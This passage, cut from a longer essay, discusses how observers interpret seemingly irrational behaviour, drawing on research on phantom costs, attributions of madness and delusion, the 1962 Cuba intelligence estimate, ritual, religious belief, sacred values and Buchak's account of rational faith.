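| His beliefs | He doesn't know what the car is worth | He will ask for more once somebody tells him |
| His goals | He wants to spite his ex-wife, who will get the proceeds | He will refuse a higher offer |
| Costs or constraints she can't see | The engine is about to fail | He will object if she brings a mechanic |
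| His rationality | He is crazy | Hard to say |

If she revises her view of his beliefs, his goals or the costs, she can still assume he is acting sensibly. If she calls him crazy, she gives up that assumption. In the café example, this means lowering b, his degree of rationality, and if b falls to 0, she can't infer anything from his offer about what he wants. "Crazy" would have explained a price of £50 or £50,000 equally well, so it hardly explains £500. A more specific diagnosis would be more useful. For example, if she has reason to think he is in a manic episode, she can expect him to give away other things this week too.

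### Phantom costs

People who receive an offer like this often suspect a catch. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray, 2024) reports ten experiments with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. Vonasch and colleagues call the imagined catch a phantom cost, and they expect people to infer one when someone should be acting in his own interest, does not seem to be, and has given no good reason.

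In the first experiment, a student offered a leftover chocolate-chip cookie to people sitting alone on a university campus. About 39% ate it. When he offered them $2 to eat it, only about 21% did, and many people said they thought something was wrong with the cookies. The researchers had planned to approach 100 people, then added another 100, which makes this result a little less secure, but the later experiments showed the same pattern. People who imagined a stranger offering them $100 to let him into their building thought of robbery, and those who imagined a fellow passenger offering them $100 to accept a lift home from the airport thought of kidnapping.

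Very high wages had a similar effect. American participants imagined being construction workers who usually earned $15 an hour, and rated how willing they would be to take a job on a scale from −10 to 10. The average was 4.1 for a job at the usual wage, but only 0.6 for one that paid $960 an hour. In Iran, people who imagined being cleaners were keener on a job at twice the normal wage than on one at twenty times the normal wage.

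A good explanation for a low price made people less suspicious. Participants imagined booking a short flight in Indonesia for which other airlines charged more than $200. They were much less willing to fly with an unfamiliar airline for $15 than for $205. But they became more willing to take the $15 flight when they read that its seats were very small and uncomfortable, which explained the price by something less bad than what they had been imagining. Vonasch and colleagues suggest that, generally, when the reasons we can see aren't enough to explain what someone does, we infer that they are hiding others.

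In these experiments, people still assumed that the other person was sensible, and they inferred a hidden downside that would make his offer sensible too. We can't tell how often people prefer this explanation to calling him crazy, because the rating questions covered danger, bad intentions and hidden downsides, but not his sanity. Some people didn't infer a hidden downside and thought instead that the advertisement for the $960 job contained a typing error.

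The participants also had something to lose, because someone who takes a stranger for a harmless eccentric may end up eating a drugged cookie. The woman who pours water on the stone offers her neighbour nothing, so he can safely call her crazy and has less reason to keep looking for her purpose.

Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, found some support for the idea that possible drawbacks make people look for a mind. They showed 664 Americans a picture of a man or one of five robots offering a parking space, in some cases with $10 for taking it. We can easily explain a machine's behaviour without a hidden motive. If a vending machine gives us too much change, for example, we assume it is faulty. Participants explained the robots' offers by programming or malfunction far more often than the man's. But they mentioned a robot's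 intentions, desires or beliefs more often when it offered money as well as the space.

### What makes a mind seem disordered

Boyer (2021), in *Detecting Mental Disorder*, asks what someone has to do to seem mad. Anthropologists had collected many local theories of madness, involving witches, spirits or an imbalance of humours, but had rarely recorded what first made people suspect that someone was mad. Boyer thinks much the same behaviour raises this suspicion everywhere, because people share tacit expectations about how a mind works.

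| What people expect | What makes them suspect a disorder |
|---|---|
| Perception causes belief | Beliefs that seem to cause perceptions |
| People control their own movements and speech | Tics, strange voices, surprise at one's own actions |
| Remarks follow from the conversation | Sudden changes of topic |
| Feelings suit events | No reaction, or the wrong one |
| Effort matches the value of the result | Great effort for something trivial |

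When someone violates one of these expectations, and nobody can explain it or it keeps happening, observers sense that the person's mind isn't working properly. They know that something has gone wrong but not what, which Boyer compares to a computer displaying "syntax error". They then turn to a local explanation, such as a witch or a spirit, and usually suppose that the witch or spirit has an ordinary mind with ordinary wants.

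The woman with the jug clearly violates the last expectation in the table. Her neighbour may still change his mind, because information about the circumstances can override the intuition. In many places, for example, people who talked aloud in the street with nobody beside them used to seem mad, but now we assume they are on the phone.

The expectations in Boyer's model differ from the assumption of rationality, since we often expect people to behave illogically. If a man loses his temper and smashes his own phone, we think him foolish but not mentally ill, because angry people do things they regret. This is an advantage of Boyer's model, because under the rationality account unreasonable acts should puzzle us, and many of them don't.

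Boyer's main illustration comes from George Devereux's case histories of the Mohave, a Native American people. Boyer looked only at what the Mohave had said about each case, and almost all of it concerned violations of psychological expectations. For example, they said that one woman, described as a nymphomaniac, sometimes didn't know what she was doing. Boyer doesn't claim this proves his model, and the evidence is weak. His full list includes bad manners, hostility to relatives and lack of motivation, so almost any behaviour that worried a family would match something on it. A better test would be to ask people from several cultures to judge acts that break only a social rule and acts that break only a psychological expectation.

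He also predicts that some disorders will go unnoticed because we have no expectations about the part of the mind they affect. People with prosopagnosia can't recognise faces, and many identify people by their voice, clothes or walk instead. If a man with this condition passes an old friend without a word, she will probably conclude that he wants to avoid her, rather than question her assumption that he can recognise her face.

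People also make the opposite mistake. According to Boyer, they often take aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by brain damage, for a kind of insanity. Someone with aphasia may know exactly what she wants to say, but we assume that muddled speech comes from muddled thought. Observers can therefore all feel strongly that a person's mind has broken down even when her reasoning is intact.

### When everyday explanations run out

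Suppose a court has convicted a woman's son of murder, and she still believes he is innocent despite overwhelming evidence. Her belief may be less reasonable than some psychiatric patients' beliefs, but we wouldn't normally call her delusional, because we know how love affects what people believe.

In *The Folk Epistemology of Delusions*, Murphy (2012) proposes that we call a belief delusional when we can't explain it in any everyday psychological terms. Those terms include good reasoning, but also wishful thinking, pride, jealousy and grief, any of which can make a foolish belief unsurprising.

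The example of the mother is Robert Nozick's, and Murphy has cited it. Wilkinson (2020) takes it up in *Expressivism about Delusion Attribution* and goes further than Murphy. He points out that psychiatrists have tried for decades to define delusion, and that every definition needs exceptions. Some delusions turn out to be true, and plenty of healthy people hold false beliefs with total conviction. A standard definition quoted in *The epistemic innocence of motivated delusions* also exempts beliefs that others in the person's culture accept, such as articles of religious faith. Wilkinson concludes that someone who says "He's delusional" is expressing a negative attitude to a belief rather than simply describing it, somewhat as "Ouch!" expresses pain without describing it.

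Murphy's proposal explains why the label depends on who uses it. An observer who knows more of the ways people come to believe things will call fewer beliefs delusional. The neighbour may think the woman is deluded about the water and illness until he hears that she lost a child to a fever in the one week she was away.

But the label doesn't always disappear when we find an explanation. In the Capgras delusion, a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to him, often his wife or mother. On one theory, he sees that the face is his mother's but no longer feels the warmth of recognising her, and concludes that she must be someone else. The psychologist Brendan Maher argued in 1974 that many delusions are reasonable responses to very strange experiences. Wilkinson thinks we would still call the man delusional if Maher were right. Murphy could answer that the missing feeling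 of familiarity is a discovery of neuropsychology, and that everyday psychology still can't explain the man's belief. That seems a fair answer. Murphy's proposal is a good account of when people use the word "delusional", but it also means that we can learn little from the word about what has gone wrong in the person.

### Jaspers and the limits of empathy

The German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers thought that no one could understand some delusions, however much they knew about people. In his *General Psychopathology* (1913), he adopted Dilthey's distinction between explaining and understanding. We understand why a friend who has hit his shin on a table is hopping and swearing, whereas we may be able to explain why a nerve fires but can't understand it in the same way.

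*Expanding the domain of the understandable in psychiatric illness* (Kendler and Campbell, 2013) describes a young woman who took a ladder and searched all the light fittings in her flat for cameras. Her search looks impossible to understand at first, but it is perfectly sensible once we know that she had been hearing voices since a fight with her boyfriend the day before. The voices commented on whatever she did, even telling her to scrub the potatoes harder. She couldn't see how they knew what she was doing. Then she remembered that an electrician had been in the flat the week before.

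Jaspers called such beliefs "delusion-like ideas", because they grow out of earlier experiences in a way we can follow. He reserved "delusions proper" for cases where nothing leads up to the belief. For example, a man watching the news suddenly becomes certain that the newsreader is speaking to him personally. He hasn't inferred this from anything, and we can find no fear or wish that would explain it. Jaspers accepted that the belief may have a cause in the brain, but such a cause doesn't give us a motive we could empathise with.

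Kendler and Campbell reply that knowing the cause can help us understand. Some brain cells that use dopamine seem to mark events as important. If they fired at the wrong moment, an ordinary news bulletin might feel full of meaning, and the man would naturally look for what it meant. Most of us have had a milder version of this experience, such as a rush of joy at an airport when we mistook a stranger for someone we love. Kendler and Campbell also consider patients who feel that someone else is moving their limbs. On one theory, the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the muscles, and a movement feels like our own only if it matches a copy. Anyone can get some idea of how a missing copy feels by raising a forearm and then letting a friend raise it.

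These theories may turn out to be wrong, but Kendler and Campbell need only show that some theory of this kind could help. The comparisons make the beginning of a delusion easier to imagine. But the traveller at the airport sees her mistake within seconds, and her case doesn't help us understand why the man with the television may go on believing for years that the newsreader was talking to him. Campbell had earlier defended a view closer to Jaspers's. *Levels and kinds of explanation* describes him as holding that the disturbance begins in a person's most basic beliefs and may then alter his experience. On this view, a man's mother feels unfamiliar because he believes she is an impostor, and although we can ask what caused the belief, he has no grounds for it.

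Phenomenologists object that the discussion focuses too much on strange beliefs. According to *Understanding incomprehensibility* (2023), schizophrenia alters the framework of a person's experience, including the sense that their thoughts and body are their own, and the beliefs are attempts to put this change into words. The psychiatrist Ludwig Binswanger had already argued against Jaspers that schizophrenia is an impaired but understandable way of existing in the world. Today's phenomenologists agree with Jaspers that there is a real break in the person's life, and that psychiatrists shouldn't explain it away to make the patient seem more like everyone else. But they want to study what produces the break and how it feels to both patient and doctor.

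They also point out that "incomprehensible" can mean several things. We may not know which brain process produced an experience, we may find nothing in the person's earlier thoughts that led to it, or we may be unable to empathise with it. Progress in neuroscience could identify the brain process without making us any better at empathy. The distinction is useful, but in drawing it they concede much of what Jaspers said.

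These limits matter less to someone who only wants to know a person's purpose. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* quotes a former patient who once stood still in a room all night, for reasons an onlooker could hardly have guessed. The patient was holding off the devil, and thought that concentrating on love and peace would send them out into the world. At dawn the challenge was over, but Ramona, the representative of Mars, was angry because the devil had been supplying Mars with energy. We may never understand how anyone comes to believe this, but if we suppose that the patient did, both the vigil and Ramona's anger make sense. An observer who thought the standing had no purpose would have been wrong, because the patient was acting reasonably on mistaken beliefs.

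### Jeppsson on intelligible psychosis

Jeppsson (2021), in *Psychosis and Intelligibility*, argues from her own experience of psychosis that other people could understand more of it than they usually think. She calls an action or belief fully intelligible to us if we can put ourselves in the person's place and grasp both what it was like and what reasons, if any, the person had. Hardly anything meets this standard, so intelligibility comes in degrees, and the same act may be more intelligible to one observer than to another.

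An act can also be irrational but easy to understand. In one of Jeppsson's examples, Tom shrieks and jumps back from a spider that he knows is harmless. Anna, who is also afraid of spiders, knows exactly how he feels. Suzy isn't afraid of them, but she can still understand him because she knows what fear is.

In another example, Tom sees Anna walking slowly across a field and putting down a small wooden stick every twenty or thirty metres. He has no idea what she is doing. She is preparing an exercise to train her dog for a tracking contest. Tom doesn't think of calling her crazy, because he assumes she could explain what she is doing. Jeppsson thinks we routinely assume this about people we take to be healthy, and too readily stop assuming it when we know someone has a serious mental illness. She argues that we have a duty to go on assuming it as far as we can.

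One of her reasons is that people who seem impossible to understand are easier to mistreat. The writer Janet Frame spent years in a New Zealand mental hospital. While on one of the better wards, she believed what she heard about the worst one, that the patients there were too insane to notice how they lived. When the hospital moved her to that ward, she learned this was false.

In Jeppsson's account, psychosis includes losing one's "bedrock", her term for the certainties we ordinarily rely on to decide what to take seriously. Someone who has lost them no longer has the usual reasons to reject a bizarre idea. If she is right, this partly fills the gap left by the airport example, because a person can't correct a mistake by appealing to certainties he no longer has. Her evidence is her memory of her own illness, as she acknowledges, and other people's psychoses may be different.

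The duty to look for reasons doesn't mean there are any, and an observer determined to find a purpose can usually invent one. Jeppsson recognises this danger and warns that telling people the "real" reason for what they did can be patronising or worse. She wants us to admit when we don't understand.

### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

Governments also have to interpret behaviour that doesn't fit their beliefs. In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was shipping large quantities of arms to Cuba, including anti-aircraft missiles. On 19 September American intelligence analysts completed a Special National Intelligence Estimate, *The Military Buildup in Cuba*. They thought the Soviet Union could gain a considerable military advantage by putting nuclear missiles on the island, but judged this unlikely because it would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and much riskier than anything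 the Soviets had tried. The first missiles had already arrived by then, and an American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October.

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, defended the judgement in a 1964 essay, *A Crucial Estimate Relived*. He argued that the evidence available in September didn't show that the missiles were coming, and that no method could reveal when an enemy was about to make a "dramatically wrong decision". In his view, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had badly misjudged how the United States would react. The analysts failed to foresee the decision because they expected him to know better.

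Kent is right that an unlikely event doesn't prove a forecast unreasonable, and he stopped well short of calling Khrushchev crazy. But he attributed most of the error to Khrushchev's judgement, when the analysts could have revised their picture of what Khrushchev wanted and believed. The United States had backed an invasion of Cuba the year before, and Khrushchev wanted to prevent another. He had far fewer long-range missiles than the Americans, and medium-range ones in Cuba would partly make up for that. He also hoped to have them in place before anyone noticed. Given these aims and that hope, the plan had a clear purpose, even though it was a reckless gamble.

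The decision may not even have been as wrong as Kent thought. Khrushchev had to remove the missiles, which was a public humiliation. In return, President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey. Very few people knew about the second concession when Kent was writing.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected in August that the Soviets were putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. He reasoned that they would hardly install so many anti-aircraft missiles unless they had something important to protect. He reached the right answer by assuming that the Soviets were acting rationally, so that assumption alone can't explain the analysts' mistake. They made an egocentric error by assuming that Khrushchev saw the risks as they did. McCone may have been partly lucky, since the anti-aircraft missiles could also have been there to defend Cuba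 against an air attack.

### Bombing and negotiating

If Kennedy and his advisers had concluded that Khrushchev was mad, they would have had little reason to bargain with him, because threats and concessions work only on someone who responds to them. The psychologists Emily Pronin, Kathleen Kennedy and Sarah Butsch tested this reasoning in *Bombing Versus Negotiating* (2006). They led some people to see terrorists as rational and others to see them as irrational. The second group was more inclined to support bombing terrorists and less inclined to support negotiating with them.

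The experiment measured what people said they preferred, and officials with more information and more at stake might choose differently. But it suggests that calling an opponent crazy can have serious effects even when it is only a guess. Believing that terrorists are irrational also doesn't clearly justify bombing them instead of negotiating. Bombing them to frighten them into giving up requires them to weigh consequences, just as negotiation does. If they can't be influenced, only an attack that leaves them unable to fight would work.

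### How to check the label

Sometimes "crazy" is a rough word for a real loss of reason. Suppose the man with the £500 car also sleeps two hours a night, talks too fast to follow and has given away his savings. A month later, after treatment, he is horrified. The diagnosis of mania describes his state better than "crazy" does. He acted against goals he had before the episode and has again now, and the change showed in many things besides the car. Someone who knew him well would notice that something was wrong sooner than a stranger would.

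When an observer calls behaviour crazy only because he has thought of no other explanation, the label reflects his own limits. For example, the neighbour first sees the woman pour water on the stone and thinks of two possible explanations. He gives a 90% chance that she is testing something and a 10% chance that she is mentally ill. She then pours water every day for a month. He estimates that only one tester in a thousand would continue that long, compared with one mentally ill person in twenty. By Bayes' rule, he should now be about 85% sure that she is ill.

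Then he hears that in some places people pour water over a stone every morning for their dead. He thinks this custom is rare, so he gives it only a fifth of the weight he first gave to illness. But nine in ten of the people who follow it would pour water every day for a month. The probability that she is ill falls to about 21%, and the custom becomes the likeliest explanation at about 75%. The woman has done nothing new, and he had been confident that she was ill because the right explanation wasn't on his list.

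The neighbour should therefore be more suspicious of the label "crazy" the less he knows about people like her. The quickest check is to ask her, or someone who grew up where she did. If her cousin finds the pouring unremarkable, the neighbour was probably confused because of his own ignorance. If the people closest to her are as puzzled as he is and say she used to be different, he has better evidence that something has changed in her.

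He can also watch how she behaves when he already knows what she wants. If she catches her train and pays her bills, her reason hasn't failed in general. She may still have a narrower problem, because people with delusions can be sensible about everything else. Her own view of the pouring also matters. If she tells him that it achieves nothing and that she would stop if she could, she is describing a compulsion. She then agrees with him that something is wrong, so he no longer has to rely only on his own sense of what is reasonable.

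If he still thinks she is irrational after all this, he should try to say which part of her thinking is irrational. Her belief that the water keeps illness away may have no sensible origin, but any careful mother who believed it would pour the water too. He would then know her purpose, even if he never understood why she held the belief.

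## Why unreadable behaviour is called acting on faith

The neighbour may stop wondering whether the woman at the gate is ill and start calling her devout once he learns that some people pour water over a stone for their dead. Suppose a man in the next street also waters a stone every morning. His family has always lived there, nobody taught him to do it, and he says only that the stone needs it. Most people would think he was mad, although the neighbour finds the woman's desire to water her stone just as hard to imagine.

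Saying that someone "acts on faith" is kinder than calling her "crazy", but it can be just as uninformative. The speaker may know what she believes, what she risks on that belief and what would make her stop. Or he may have given up looking for her reasons and want to be polite.

### Beliefs that other people share

The standard definition of delusion exempts beliefs that others in the person's culture accept. The exemption would therefore cover the woman's belief about the dead, but not the man's belief that his stone needs water.

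Murphy describes a homeless man, Ed, who heard a tree tell him that the park was a good place to sleep. During the night the sprinklers soaked him. The tree then apologised, explaining that trees like water and it hadn't realised that he wouldn't. Ed accepted the apology. In the 1960s the Uduk, who live near the border between Sudan and Ethiopia, told the anthropologist Wendy James that ebony trees overhear conversations and know what witches are doing. Uduk diviners burn ebony over water and use the smudges to identify a person's trouble and its remedy. Ed seems ill to us and the diviners don't, although neither belief is more plausible.

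The philosopher Richard Samuels attributes the difference to testimony. The Uduk learned about ebony from people they had reason to trust, as most of us learned about bacteria, whereas nobody had told Ed that trees talk. Murphy thinks this is too narrow, because we don't call people deluded whenever they lack good testimony. A man who overrates his own singing lacks it too, but vanity is enough to explain his belief. Murphy counts learning from one's culture as another everyday explanation.

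Research on cultural learning helps explain how people come to believe such strange things without being ill. Will Gervais, Joseph Henrich and colleagues argued in 2011 that striking ideas are easy to remember, but that this isn't enough to make people believe them, since people also remember fairy tales without believing them. Learners also notice how many people around them share a belief, and whether people they admire do. They look for signs of sincerity too, such as fasting or sacrifice, which would be a waste for anyone who was only pretending. A girl who sees her mother carry water up from the river for the stone has good evidence that her mother's belief is sincere.

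The psychiatrist Anthony Storr criticised this exemption, complaining that we call belief systems world religions when they have millions of followers, even though they may be just as irrational as a patient's. Martin Davies and colleagues objected that a belief formed in the way patients form delusions should be classed with delusions, however many people share it. That is right in principle, but the number of believers is still evidence about how each of them came to believe. Thousands of people are unlikely to have developed the same disorder and reached the same conclusion about ebony, so they probably learned it from each other.

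The exemption is harder to apply to beliefs about oneself. Everyone in the woman's village may believe that the dead want water, but nobody else there believes that her grandfather spoke to her this morning and asked for the neighbour's well. Psychiatrists then have to consider how the belief affects her. In 1999 Emmanuelle Peters and colleagues compared Hare Krishnas and Druids with patients who had delusions. The religious groups accepted about as many delusional statements as the patients, but were much less distressed and preoccupied by them.

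Where the exemption clearly applies, it gives us a reason to think the woman is well, but it still doesn't explain why she pours. Boyer (2021), in *Human Cultures through the Scientific Lens*, points out that "it is in their culture" often explains nothing. If we say that Mongols consult shamans because it is in their culture, we mean only that many Mongols consult shamans because many Mongols do. To explain the practice, we would have to describe how each generation comes to accept it from the one before.

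### When the movement seems to be the purpose

An observer who knows nothing about a person's culture can still attribute some kind of purpose to their behaviour. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, showed American adults an animated character called Tim, who jumped, slid left and came back, then jumped, slid right and came back, and so on. For 26 viewers, the scene also contained coloured balls and boxes, so that Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by colour, and all 26 said he intended to do this. Of the 102 viewers who watched the same movements in an empty space, about half (50) said he intended to make the movements themselves, for example "to jump and roll around". About a third (33) gave him an outside goal, such as reaching for something the viewers couldn't see.

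These answers affected what viewers expected to happen next. Of the viewers who thought only that Tim wanted to move as he did, 36 out of 43 expected the pattern to continue. Viewers who had seen the same empty space but thought he was after something outside himself expected it no more often than chance.

Schachner and Carey tested whether people describe the movements because they have nothing better to say. They asked a new group what Tim was keeping secret, which nobody could know. No one said it was his movements, and most said they didn't know or that he had no secret. In the same experiment, some viewers saw a machine push Tim along the same path while he slept. None of these 30 thought he intended to move that way.

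Schachner and Carey think that we treat movement itself as the goal only when an action is clearly intentional and doesn't serve any plausible outside goal efficiently. They explain this with Bayes' rule. Every possible sequence of movements could be someone's goal, so any particular sequence is very unlikely to be the goal before we see it. An outside goal such as sorting balls starts out more probable, and if the movements serve it well, it remains the more probable explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann worried about the explanation that a person always wants to do exactly what she is doing, which fits any behaviour. People seem to use a version of it only as a last resort, which is a sensible restriction.

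The woman's slow pouring is clearly intentional, and few people would consider a wet stone a plausible goal. Her neighbour may therefore conclude that pouring itself is her goal. He should then expect her to pour even after a night of heavy rain, when someone who only wanted the stone wet would stay indoors. But his conclusion doesn't explain why pouring matters to her or imply that she is devout. Only one of the 102 viewers suggested that Tim was performing a ritual, and seven said that he was dancing.

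### The ritual stance

The psychologist Cristine Legare and the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse propose that we can interpret an action in two ways. In the "instrumental stance", we look for the physical effect that makes the action worthwhile. In the "ritual stance", we assume that no such effect explains it and that people do it because it is customary. Someone who takes the ritual stance should copy the action exactly, because she cannot tell which parts matter.

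Legare, Whitehouse and colleagues tested this with children, who watched a woman tap blocks on a board, put them back and press her fists together. She then used another block to slide open a box. In one version she put that block back where it came from and closed the box, so everything ended as it had begun. In the other she took an object hidden behind the box, opened the lid with it and left it in the box. The children copied her more accurately when nothing had changed.

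Schachner and Carey offer a simpler explanation. When an action changes nothing, children may conclude that the movements were the goal, so copying the goal means copying the movements. They showed adults Tim holding a star, with a box marked with a star further along. When he jumped towards the box and stopped, none of 30 viewers thought that jumping was his goal. When he jumped towards it and back again, 10 out of 30 did. When he then jumped towards the box once more and finished nearer to it, 12 out of 30 did. This suggests that viewers saw jumping as the goal because his route made no sense as a way of reaching the box, not because he ended where he began.

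This counts against the idea that a lack of physical change triggers the ritual stance, but the two accounts are otherwise compatible. An observer who concludes "she wants to make these movements" may naturally ask who taught her to want that, and one answer is "it is what one does".

Watching a ritual may also change how people see the objects used in it. In *Adopting the ritual stance*, Kapitány and Nielsen (2015) showed adults videos of someone performing either unfamiliar ritual actions or ordinary ones on a set of objects. Viewers thought the ritual had left the objects physically unchanged, but rated them as more special and more desirable. In *The ritual stance and the precaution system* (2017), the same researchers tested 484 American adults and distinguished how a ritual action is supposed to work from why the person is doing it. Objects seemed more special when viewers couldn't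 see how the action worked, whether or not they were told its purpose.

But a later experiment with 101 adults, reported in *Ritualized Objects* (Kapitány and Nielsen, 2019), didn't confirm this. Kapitány and Nielsen registered their predictions beforehand and found that ritual actions alone weren't enough to change how people saw an object. The viewers did remember ritual actions in more detail than ordinary ones. On this evidence, a strange action makes us watch closely, but it is much less certain that it makes us think the stone is sacred.

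The anthropologists Caroline Humphrey and James Laidlaw argued that ritual also changes the connection between an act and the intention behind it. The Theopolis Institute's summary of their view illustrates the usual connection with Judas, whose kiss was a betrayal and not a greeting because he meant it to point Jesus out to the soldiers. In a ritual, what someone has in mind no longer determines what she has done. The woman at the gate may be thinking about her shopping while she pours, but if she has chosen to perform the rite, she has performed it. So her cousin can be right about what she is doing even if he is wrong about why.

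### Half-understood beliefs

Her own explanation may help the neighbour less than he hopes. Suppose she tells him that the dead drink the water. He might expect her to pour more on hot days, or to worry when the stone dries with no sign that anyone has drunk from it. She does neither, and he starts to doubt her sincerity or her sanity.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber had a similar experience among the Dorze of southern Ethiopia, when an old man asked him to kill a dragon that had a heart of gold and a horn on the nape of its neck. In *Apparently Irrational Beliefs* (1982), Sperber distinguishes factual beliefs from representational beliefs. If I have a factual belief that it is raining, I treat the rain as part of the world. If I have a representational belief, I believe that a statement is true, and I can do so without fully understanding it, as many people do with statements about curved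 space. Sperber thinks this is rational if I have good reason to trust the people who told me. On his view, an observer who finds such a belief absurd has often given it a more definite meaning than the believer did.

In an earlier book, Sperber described the Dorze belief that leopards are Christians and keep the fasts of the Ethiopian Church. A Dorze man nevertheless guards his animals as carefully on fast days as on any other. Anyone who predicted his behaviour from this belief alone would expect him to leave his animals unguarded on fast days. A person with an ordinary factual belief that leopards don't hunt on Fridays would probably do so.

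In *Religious credence is not factual belief* (2014), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues more broadly that what he calls religious credences differ from factual beliefs. Factual beliefs, he thinks, guide us in every setting, support our other thoughts and give way to evidence. Even a child pretending that mud is a pie knows it is mud, and doesn't eat it. Religious credences, in his view, mostly guide people in particular settings, such as worship, express what a group stands for, and respond more to special authorities than to evidence. Some findings fit this description. Rita Astuti and Paul Harris reported in 2008 that after hearing a story about a dead man's tomb, Vezo villagers in Madagascar were more likely to say that his mind still worked than after hearing one about his medical treatment and death.

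Neil Levy (2017) replied in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* that whether ordinary factual beliefs guide behaviour also depends on the setting. Someone may know that there are no buses on Sundays and still wait at the stop. If factual beliefs also fail to guide people whenever nothing brings them to mind, the villagers' answers don't show that religious belief is a different kind of attitude. Levy's reply seems right about this evidence. Van Leeuwen could still be right about some believers, because forgetting a belief is different from remembering it and seeing no reason to act on it.

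To predict what the woman will do, the neighbour needs to find out how much of her behaviour the belief affects, which he can do without settling this dispute. If she takes a jug whenever the family travels and won't let her children leave the house before she has poured, the belief guides much of her life. If she forgets about it on holiday, he should expect it to affect little of what she does away from the gate.

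### Values that an observer has to take as given

He may understand her belief but still find the value she places on the dead foreign. The sociologist Max Weber discussed such cases in *Economy and Society*, published shortly after his death in 1920. He thought that the more radically someone's ultimate values differ from our own, the harder it is to understand them by empathy. Sometimes we can still grasp them intellectually. When we can't, we may have to accept them as given and try to understand the person's actions in light of them. His examples were acts of religious and charitable zeal, for people who feel none, and fanatical rationalism, for people who abhor it.

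Weber's procedure is risky, because assuming a strong enough desire can make any act look sensible. The neighbour can reduce this risk by checking whether the same value explains many of the woman's acts. If honouring the dead matters to her more than almost anything, he would expect her to visit graves, keep her father's letters and refuse to move house. If she does none of these things, he has only described her pouring in grander terms without explaining it.

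He also needs to know what kind of value it is. Suppose he wants the stone gone and offers her £500 to let him move it. If she refuses, he may conclude that £500 isn't enough. But a higher offer could make her angrier, because she would think he was asking her to sell her dead.

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported such a reaction in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007). They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about imaginary peace deals. Each deal required the participants' side to give up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some versions added a material benefit, such as money. In others, the opposing side also gave up something it held sacred.

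Among the settlers, 46% thought it was never permissible to give up part of the land, however great the benefit. Ginges and colleagues called people with such views moral absolutists. Adding a material benefit to a deal made absolutists on both sides angrier and more supportive of violence against it. A symbolic sacrifice by the opposing side reduced both their anger and their support for violence, although it brought them no material gain. The deals were imaginary, and real negotiations might go differently, but the same pattern appeared in all three groups.

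A negotiator who sees people get angrier as he offers more money for land may well decide that they are irrational or blinded by faith. Assuming that they value the land enormously wouldn't explain their anger, because giving it up for money should still be better than giving it up for nothing. To understand their anger, he has to suppose that taking money would turn a painful concession into a sale. He can then also see why an apology might achieve more than a billion dollars.

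### Faith as a commitment to take risks

So far, "faith" has meant little more than religious belief or strong attachment. The philosopher Lara Buchak defines it much more exactly in *Faith and Rational Deference to Authority*. On her definition, you have faith in a claim if you are willing to take risks on it without looking for further evidence, and to keep taking them even if evidence against it turns up. If you have faith that a friend keeps secrets, you confide in her without asking around first, and you keep confiding in her after someone tells you that she gossips.

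An act is a risk on a claim if it turns out better than the alternative when the claim is true and worse when the claim is false. In *Rational Faith and Justified Belief*, Buchak adds that a person can have faith in a claim only if she cares whether it is true, has a positive attitude towards it and isn't already certain of it from the evidence. You can have faith that your friend passed an exam, but not after she has shown you the result. A person with faith may still examine evidence. A theologian, for example, may study arguments about God all her life, provided she doesn't wait for the outcome before deciding how to live.

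Buchak argues that such faith can be rational, but only if the person already has good evidence for the claim, any evidence against it is unlikely to be conclusive, and commitment brings a benefit she would lose by backing out.

Suppose a woman is 80% sure that her friend is discreet. Confiding in a discreet friend is worth 10 to her, confiding in a gossip is worth −20, and saying nothing is worth 0. She could ask an acquaintance about her friend, but he would mistake a discreet person for a gossip 30% of the time and recognise a real gossip only 70% of the time.

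- If she asks him and confides only after a good report, she can expect 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 20 = 4.4.
- If she confides without asking, she can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- If trusting a discreet friend unconditionally makes the friendship better, so that confiding is worth 12 and not 10, she can expect 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 20 = 5.6.

So she should ask around unless commitment has a value of its own. Suppose the acquaintance tells her, unasked, that her friend is a gossip. By Bayes' rule, she should now be only 63% sure of her friend. Confiding is then worth about −1 without the benefit of commitment but still slightly more than 0 with it, so a woman with faith keeps confiding when a more cautious one stops. If she then finds her secret in someone else's letter and her confidence falls to 20%, even the woman with faith should stop.

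In this example, rational faith changes what she does only while her confidence is between 62.5% and about 67%. A greater benefit from commitment would widen that range. Buchak's own example is Moses leading his people out of Egypt while the pharaoh keeps changing his mind. If Moses reconsidered each time the pharaoh did, he would never get them across the border.

### How faith makes behaviour predictable

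People often say someone acted on faith when they couldn't have predicted what he did. But on Buchak's definition, faith should make people easier to predict, because their behaviour no longer follows every change in the evidence. Suppose the neighbour wonders whether the woman is testing whether the water keeps illness away, or has faith that it does.

| What happens | If she is trying it out | If she has faith in it |
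|---|---|---|
| He offers to compare illness on the street before and after she began | She wants to see the figures before going on | She may be curious, but pours whatever they show |
| One of her children catches a cold | She begins to doubt it and may stop | She goes on pouring |
| Several people in the house die of a fever | She has probably stopped already | She may lose her faith and stop for good |

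The neighbour can make these predictions without sharing her faith or thinking it rational. People may keep their faith much longer than Buchak's conditions allow, and observers can learn how long from what they have already ignored.

Buchak also thinks that trusting an authority over one's own reasoning is a special case of faith. Augustine, Maimonides and al-Ghazali recommended something like it to believers, and in the Confucian tradition Xunzi urged people to defer to the ancient sages. If the woman pours because her grandmother told her to, she may not be able to give any other reason. Her neighbour can still predict that she will change the hour or the amount if her grandmother says so, but not if he argues for it himself.

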